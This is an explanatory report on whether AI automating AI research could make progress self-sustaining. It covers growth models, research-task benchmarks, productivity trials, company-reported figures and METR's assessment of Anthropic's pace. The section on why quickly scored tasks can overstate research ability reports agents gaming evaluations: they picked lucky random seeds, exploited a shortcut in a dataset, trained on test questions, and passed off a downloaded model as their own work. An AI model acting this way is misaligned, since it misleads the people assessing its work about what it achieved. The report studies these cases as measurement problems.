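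The central capability estimate also relies on just 15 of the 96 tasks, those that took people longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than an hour would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. Assuming that tasks can't substitute for one another at all would have much the same effect, and making both changes would lower the returns to about 0.5.

The model also leaves out compute for experiments. Tadepalli estimates whether AI labour can replace human labour, not whether labour can replace experiments, so the 49 per cent estimate depends on assuming that the problem Whitfill and Wu studied does not arise. AI could also become much better than people at choosing research directions, which could make a takeoff more likely, but the model includes this only as a gain in efficiency.

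These definitions matter when applying the result to a new model. In Tadepalli's terms, writing better code with the same compute is a gain in efficiency, though most people would call it a gain in capability. An impressive new model might improve in both. To tell whether it did, one would need to know which new research tasks it can do and how much compute it needs to do the old ones equally well. A higher time horizon is a rough indication of the first but doesn't measure the second.

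### Tasks that resist automation

In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain for people, but progress can still accelerate if the share of those tasks shrinks fast enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a wider economy. In its model, discoveries in one research sector help the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough.

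In a simple simulation, Chan and colleagues fully automate software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors. Growth in the model then becomes infinite, reaching a singularity, within six years. This supports the possibility of explosive growth, but it isn't evidence for a takeoff driven by software alone, because hardware improves and investment rises too. A singularity within six years also doesn't imply a takeoff within months. Chan and colleagues note that no data exist on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

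The other feedback loops may be stronger than the software loop. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These figures are judgements, but they are consistent with the estimates of r, which put the software loop close to its threshold. The slower hardware loops could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop could not.

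### The productivity gain a new model would need

Cunningham and colleagues turn these uncertain estimates into a test for each new model. They assume that software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, so r is 1. They estimate from past models that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which means raising it by about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have met the condition if it had made Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

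Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation gives a lower figure for recent models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high, because the engineers probably overestimated the gain and human labour is only one input to research.

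However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the fourfold gain had all come in the last eight points, it would have averaged 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. It would be about 8 per cent with Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, and about 19 per cent with the chess estimate of 0.83. The uncertainty about r is therefore large enough to reverse the conclusion.

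The size of the jump does not affect the result of this test. At 9 per cent per point, a new model that gained 16 points at once would make research four times as productive, but the gain per point would still be below the 15 per cent that self-sustaining progress requires.

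## Controlled tests of AI on AI research tasks

Applying Cunningham and colleagues' test to a new model requires knowing how much the model adds to research, which a general index of ability doesn't measure. Several groups have therefore tested models on AI research tasks under controlled conditions, usually with a set goal, a time limit and a comparison with humans. Models have become far better at running experiments towards a given goal, and since late 2025 they have also improved quickly at designing experiments. There is much less evidence that they can choose problems worth working on.

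### Optimising towards a fixed score

Anthropic repeats one test with every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

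The rise from 3 to 52 amounts to about four doublings in eleven months. The multiple depends on how much of the starting code's running time is wasted, so it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview could make Anthropic's own training runs 52 times as fast. A perfect optimiser would make a 100-minute program ten times as fast if 90 of those minutes were avoidable, but only 1.1 times as fast if 10 were. Anthropic makes this point in a footnote and recommends comparing models with one another instead of relying on the multiple itself. That comparison is good evidence of progress in optimising code. The human figure is less informative because it gives the time to reach a factor of 4, not how far an expert could get in a month.

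Whether AI agents or human experts score higher on AI research tasks can depend on the time limit. In 2024, Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems that both groups attempted. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

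*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a larger part of a developer's work. Each agent had ten hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, to raise a small base model's score on a single benchmark. The base model had been through only the main training run and was poor at following instructions. The agent had to find its own data and write its own training code. The tests used four base models and seven benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to health advice.

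The human comparison was the official version of each model, which a company's engineers had trained to follow instructions. In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the official models and 7.5 per cent for the unmodified base models. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base models' average to 18.1 per cent without any training, so the agent's gain over them is smaller than it looks.

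Agents have since come much closer to the official models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer scores for three of the four base models. On one of them, Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average score from 4.5 to 36.5 per cent, while the official version scored 44.8 per cent. The agent therefore closed 79 per cent of the gap between the base and official versions. The best agent in March closed 36 per cent, but that figure covers all four base models.

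The remaining gap varies widely by task. GPT-5.6 Sol's version of the model scored 93.5 per cent at function calling (writing correctly formatted commands to other programs), against 84 for the official version. In creative writing it scored 13.6 against 49.2. Rank and colleagues had already found agents beating official models at function calling. They noted that companies have the advantage of using thousands of GPU hours, but agents have the advantage of being able to optimise for one score at the expense of everything else, while companies need a model that is good at many things.

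### Designing experiments

An agent that tunes a training recipe may need few ideas of its own. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents an open problem in AI safety: training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. People supervising AI systems more capable than themselves face a similar problem. A score of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means that it does as well as if trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and a strong model trained on correct answers is right 80 per cent of the time, a score of 0.23 means 64.6 per cent accuracy and a score of 0.97 means 79.4 per cent.

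Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a total cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. The researchers had expected some of the agents' successful methods to fail.

This result is impressive, but the comparison with people was uneven. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week. They also started from the human result, as the graph in Anthropic's summary of the study shows, and the people had only adapted existing methods. The researchers chose the problem and the scoring rule. They also got better results when they gave each agent a different direction to explore, because agents without one soon converged on a few similar ideas.

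The agents' methods worked less well outside the dataset they were developed on, which contained preferences between chatbot answers. When Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming, the best one worked on both, but the other failed on programming. The researchers then tried a high-scoring method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

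One failed transfer is weak evidence that such methods never scale, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge properly. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy, and the best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But a method that works on a small model contributes to a takeoff only once it improves the models that do the research.

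The benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) has a much stronger human comparison. It is meant to measure research taste separately from programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they test the last two. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back.

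The eight tasks are open-ended and include choosing training data, predicting human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and at least two attempted each task. The experts used the same coding agent as the models and had the same limit of 40 hours of computation on one H100 within 120 hours of elapsed time. They were not allowed to use AI to design experiments. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline.

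The main measure is the compute multiplier. If an expert needs 20 GPU hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the best models available at each date doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

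This is the best evidence so far that recent gains in general ability include a skill that AI research needs. It also matters for the shortage of compute for experiments, because a researcher who needs half as many GPU hours per result can get twice as many results from the same chips. But the three-month figure is based on models released over less than a year and has an interval of 1.7 to 5 months. The multipliers also vary greatly between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure.

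The models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, show no such acceleration. Relative to the expert's result, they have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two findings are compatible because progress on a task usually slows as the easy gains run out. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 95 after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that reaches 100 after 20 hours is twice as efficient, even if it then stops at 105. A rapidly rising multiplier therefore means that models match the experts sooner, but their final scores need not rise in proportion.

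Models also have weaknesses in handling evidence. The strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied when only the random starting point changed, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. However, newer models make better use of long time limits than older ones. After 30 hours of computation, 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's runs were still improving, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's.

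Jaffe and Sherburn separately tested how well models predict the outcome of an experiment, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use compute to get it. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess (that the next score will equal the last) and the limit set by random variation. At the current rate, they would not close 90 per cent of it until 2030. This part of research judgement seems to be improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier.

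### Choosing what to investigate

Every TasteVal task specifies the problem to work on. *rTaste* (2026), which has agents decide what to test after reading a published paper, notes that most benchmarks for research agents do the same. But in an AI company, someone has to decide whether to spend the next month on training data, network design or something nobody has tried.

Anthropic tested a smaller decision of this kind, choosing the next step in a working session. Its researchers reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which staff had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when the human had taken an unhelpful direction. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the human's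 was better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

The improvement has some value, but the 64 per cent figure does not measure how often Mythos Preview makes better decisions than Anthropic's staff, because the researchers chose moments when the humans had made poor choices. At another 127 moments, when the human's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If people made a poor choice at one moment in five, a model with these two success rates would win about 29 per cent of all comparisons. The judge also knew the outcome of the human's choice but had to guess the outcome of the model's.

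Models do worse at comparing whole research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked a panel of experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. They estimate that an individual expert would agree with the panel's verdict 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. This test measures agreement with experts' preferences, and the experts could be wrong about which project would succeed.

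Original ideas are even rarer. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' submissions by how much they borrowed from published work. Most used known recipes or combined known parts, a few changed one of the parts, and none contained a component new to the literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs contained no new components either.

None of the human submissions contained a new component either, so this doesn't show that people are more inventive. Seventy-two per cent combined known parts and 8 per cent modified a known part. An expert with 40 hours and a clear target has little reason to risk time on an untested idea. TasteVal therefore doesn't show whether models could invent something like the transformer. Such inventions are rare, which makes any short test of that ability difficult.

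Anthropic argues that it may not matter much, because inventions of that size come years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a reasonable account of recent AI research, but if people still have to choose research directions, Thorstad's limit on partial automation applies. If choosing them took 5 per cent of research effort, for example, research could become at most 20 times as fast.

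In Jaffe and Sherburn's calculation, whether progress sustains itself depends heavily on how much human work remains. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they put this rate into Cunningham and colleagues' growth model. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. The calculation also assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as it does on TasteVal.

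### Why quickly scored tasks can overstate research ability

When a task returns a score within minutes, a model can succeed by trying hundreds of variations and keeping the best one, without understanding why it works. A researcher at a frontier company may have to wait weeks for the results of a large experiment, and may not know whether the measured improvement is the one that matters.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the models rely on a clear score by making "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the model didn't know exactly how its work would be scored and had to build its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the baseline experts had worked with a clear score. But if the effect is real, working without a clear score roughly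 halves the multiplier for both models, so TasteVal would overstate how good models are at messier research while giving about the right rate of improvement.

Fast scoring also lets agents raise their scores by luck. Suppose a method's result varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point. An agent that runs it 100 times and submits the best result will gain about 2.5 points on average without improving the method. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study selected favourable random starting points in this way. They also discovered that the most common answer to each problem in the mathematics dataset was usually correct, which let them score well without solving the problem of weak supervision.

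In tests by Rank and colleagues, some agents trained on the test questions, or downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own work. The researchers used another AI model to detect this, and gave the offending runs the base model's score. Such checks remove known forms of cheating from the results, but they don't help when an honest solution scores well without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

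METR researchers reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject many AI-written code changes that pass a standard benchmark's automatic tests. A test can confirm that a bug is gone, but maintainers also care whether the change is readable and fits the rest of the code, since they will have to work with it for years. A model's pass rate can therefore rise well above the share of its work that people would use.

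Tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates many tasks resembling those in PostTrainBench, so that models can learn from agents' attempts at them. This may make models better at AI research. But a model will probably improve more on the kind of task it has practised than on research in general, so readers will need to interpret later PostTrainBench scores more cautiously.

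The same doubt affects evidence from inside the companies. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found its models improving about twice as fast as before, relied heavily on tasks with clear answers. For less tidy work, Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

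Benchmarks can understate research ability too. An average TasteVal run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, and a company could spend the difference on more attempts or more thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its cost rose by about half and its compute multiplier by 38 per cent, although the confidence interval for that gain includes zero.

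### Whether AI makes human researchers faster

Until AI does the whole job, its effect on progress depends on how much faster people work with it. Randomised trials measure this by allowing AI only for randomly chosen people or tasks. Early trials gave conflicting results. According to the review *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), programmers with an AI assistant were 55.8 per cent faster on one small, well-defined task, and developers in three company trials completed about 26 per cent more tasks.

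In a METR study in early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. This is a good reason to distrust staff surveys as a measure of AI's contribution, but the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's.

A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) published the results in February. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Forty-seven new developers took an estimated 4 per cent less time (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

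METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI cuts the time for half of a developer's tasks by three-quarters and makes no difference to the other half, it saves 37.5 per cent on average, but a trial that includes only the other half will find no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

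METR's newest design avoids part of this problem by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months apart. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

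This is close to the evidence that the argument about the next model needs, because it compares how much two models help people do research. But it is a small pilot, and speeding up a script is the kind of quickly scored optimisation at which models have improved most. It gives no reason to expect the same factor when people are deciding what to study or interpreting a confusing result.

Faster individual work also may not speed up a whole organisation. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The firms were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them could affect the results. AI agents raised coding output, but reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision, so software output rose less than coding output. Suppose writing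 code takes half of a project's time, and review and everything else take a quarter each. If AI makes writing code four times as fast but doubles review time, the project finishes only 1.14 times as fast.

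## What AI companies report about AI in their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI published figures in 2026 on how much of their research and development their own models do. These figures come from everyday work, rather than benchmarks, at companies where a software-driven takeoff might begin. But most measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent use, which can grow much faster than research progress.

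### Code and staff estimates

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit files and run programs. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024.

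Code output stayed flat through 2024, although Anthropic had released three generations of Claude by then. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed more steeply in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. A new generation seems to speed up coding most when it changes how people can use the model.

Anthropic says the factor of 8 almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. However, many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, so quality may not have suffered much.

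In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The estimate also includes gains that earlier models already provided. If someone already produced 3 times as much with the previous model, an estimate of 4 times would mean that Mythos Preview raised their output by only a further third.

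In an earlier survey by Anthropic, staff reported a productivity gain of 50 per cent, or a factor of 1.5, and most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. The rise from 1.5 to 4 is so large that the models probably became much more useful in between, even if people overestimated the gain both times.

There are good reasons to think they did overestimate it. Respondents to an AI usage survey by METR (2026) said AI had made them 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how much the developers in METR's first trial had overestimated AI's help. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, questions and framing of the report's staff survey, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall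 level of risk.

### Work that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure that comes closer to the automation threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much R&D AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Chan and colleagues report that in August, AI completed 26 per cent of R&D work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. Anthropic says Claude "leads" this work, according to Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

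That is very fast growth, but AI's share can rise even if people do as much as before. If a team still completes 100 tasks and AI adds 35 more, AI's share is 26 per cent, although it has replaced no human work. In Anthropic's earlier survey, 27 per cent of the work people did with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes, though useful, didn't save it four years of work.

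OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June, agents across the research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes this as agents doing three days' work for every one that researchers do, but the figure measures running time, not results. One agent per researcher running day and night would account for 3 of the 3.1 workdays.

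By then, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each consumed more than $7,000 worth a day.

Both companies also track how often their agents succeed, but they define success differently. Anthropic has Claude judge each coding session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from 26 to 76 per cent in the six months to May. OpenAI also counts successes in which a person stepped in. Its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

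| Measure | Company | Figure in 2026 | What could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that AI wrote | Anthropic | over 80% (May) | Wordy or unimportant code |
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | Anthropic | 8 times (second quarter) | Wordy or unimportant code |
| Staff's estimate of their output, compared with no AI | Anthropic | 4 times (March) | Overconfidence |
| R&D work with only high-level supervision | Anthropic | 26% (August) | Extra tasks of low priority |
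| Agent time per unit of human time | OpenAI | 3.1 times (August) | Slow or wasted runs |

None of these figures shows that current systems have reached the automation threshold. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

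### From faster work to faster progress

If AI makes 90 per cent of the work on a project ten times as fast and leaves the other 10 per cent unchanged, a project that took 100 hours now takes 19, with 9 for the faster part and 10 for the rest. The whole project goes about 5.3 times as fast.

Waiting for compute lowers the speedup further. If the same project also involves 100 hours of waiting for experiments to finish, its total time falls from 200 hours to 119, which is only 1.7 times as fast. Researchers can work on something else in the meantime, but any step that depends on an experiment's result still has to wait for it.

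The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was producing so much code. Claude now also checks every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the Claude website. That is impressive because human engineers had missed those bugs, but the test didn't measure how many bugs people catch that Claude would miss.

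At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. The company notes that its compute has also grown a lot since 2025, so better agents may not be the main reason. Its researchers seem to have a use for almost any chip that becomes available. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August for security reasons, the compute used for that work fell by 59 per cent within a week, and increased use for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. With so little spare compute, a larger AI workforce would mostly compete for chips already in use.

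Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold rise in code still implies a large gain in research output. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every result required a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only double the number of results and the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code would be impossible, so researchers must be using extra code in place of other work, for example by testing ideas they would once have debated. If code and other work count equally and can partly replace each other, eight times as much code might give about 2.8 (√8) times the output.

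Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. A commenter on Kwa's post describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. If AI research works the same way, much of the extra code goes into ideas that were not worth testing earlier, and useful results could increase by well under a factor of 2. We can't tell whether this is happening by counting lines of code, because a good idea and a bad one may need the same number.

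### METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace

A better approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve and then ask why. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later growth look steeper, or because its models are less tuned to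 benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Lorica reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

But METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not have Mythos Preview then, so that model's capability jump can't be the only cause of the faster pace since October 2025. The jump may have sustained or strengthened an acceleration that had already begun for other reasons.

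### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of 2, because capability grows through both training compute and better software. If each normally contributes half of the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to triple for the total to double. If software normally contributes two-thirds, software progress has to become 2.5 times as fast.

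Software progress in turn depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than usual, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast then takes about 6 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes a growing amount of labour. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers would now have to be working about 10 times as fast.

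Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain from the company's internal models. The two figures agree well, but both are very uncertain.

Anthropic once estimated, when its staff were reporting a 4x productivity gain, that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers working about 5x as fast would be enough. Because these estimates are so far apart, even a perfectly accurate staff survey would leave the speed of progress very uncertain.

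METR's result also bears on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop a takeoff. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of software progress. By Cotra's reasoning, the pace has already more than doubled. If METR is right about both the size of the acceleration and its cause, labour must substitute for compute more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies. But METR's lowest estimate of the acceleration, 1.1, would fit even a severe shortage.

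### The distance to a self-sustaining loop

A doubling of the pace does not show that progress can sustain its own acceleration. Under Cunningham and colleagues' test, assuming r = 1, self-sustaining acceleration requires research productivity to rise by about 15 per cent for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026, they estimated the actual gain at 9 per cent at most.

The newer staff estimates allow a rough update. The reported gain roughly tripled between March and early November, from 4 times to about 12. At 15 per cent per point, the rate the loop requires, productivity would triple in about 8 points. If Anthropic's best model improved by 15 points over those months, for example, productivity rose by only about 7.6 per cent per point, half the required rate.

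Counting labour as only one input widens the gap. If labour and compute have equal weight, tripling labour raises total research effort by a factor of 1.7, or 3.7 per cent per point, which is a quarter of the required gain. On these assumptions, Anthropic's researchers could report large speed-ups even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself.

Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for a software-driven takeoff, but that newer systems are likely approaching it. The staff estimates do not clearly support the second claim, which requires the gain per point to rise, not just the total gain. They don't refute it either, because the figure of 12 is informal, the two estimates may not have come from the same question, and a higher r would lower the requirement.

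### The companies' interests and the missing data

While METR was at work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the sale could be the biggest of its kind ever. Investors are likely to pay more for a company whose models are improving quickly. Evidence of rapid acceleration also supports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's September call for the industry to slow down. OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, then judged by its own measurements that it had met that goal.

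Anthropic also has a reason to report a lower number. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met if progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

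The difference between 1.97 and 2 times the old pace doesn't matter for the growth of AI, but it can determine whether a company says it has crossed its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. Even so, twice the old pace is far below the automation threshold.

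METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, but it used free access to the company's models, and Anthropic had the right to redact the report. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is plausible, since such information would be valuable to competitors. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's main judgements, including the 80 per cent that it attributes to AI. Mowshowitz notes that they also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Whether a shortage of compute or slow training runs will cap progress is one of the most disputed premises in the argument for a takeoff.

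Chan and colleagues list other data that outsiders lack, including how companies divide their R&D spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Economists need these figures to estimate the returns to research effort. Voluntary reporting is incomplete and uneven, and mandatory reporting rules mostly don't require such figures. Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates compute. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), compares agent use with labour costs, tracks how researchers spend their time and includes an internal version of the Epoch index.

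These measures would be more useful if companies reported them separately for each new model. To find out whether a capability jump strengthens the feedback loop, a company could give some research teams the old model and similar teams the new one, with the same compute budget, and compare how much each group improves the company's software.

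## Simulations and forecasts of takeoff speed

Until companies publish such comparisons, forecasters have to estimate the missing numbers from past data, small surveys and their own judgement. Most then simulate AI progress many times, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. Some assume that AI has crossed the automation threshold and estimate how fast progress would be afterwards, while others try to predict when AI will cross it.

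### Davidson's 2023 model

In January 2023 Tom Davidson published an economic model of AI takeoff, which Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten describes in detail. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

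The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in software. Davidson guessed that AI would most likely need about 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all jobs as to do a fifth of them, with a range from ten times to a billion times. Effective compute grows faster as AI improves, because better AI attracts more investment in chips and does more of the research on both chips and software.

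Software progress becomes very fast once AI matches human researchers, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. In one of Davidson's examples, a tenth of the compute that trained the model can run 100 million copies. If doubling software efficiency takes 4 million years of researchers' work, those copies could do it in about two weeks if they divided the work perfectly. Davidson estimated that it would take roughly a month.

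When Alexander changed the model's inputs, the date of human-level AI moved easily, but the burst of rapid progress usually remained. The burst disappeared if extra researchers hardly helped, if bottlenecks dominated completely, or under the model's conservative preset.

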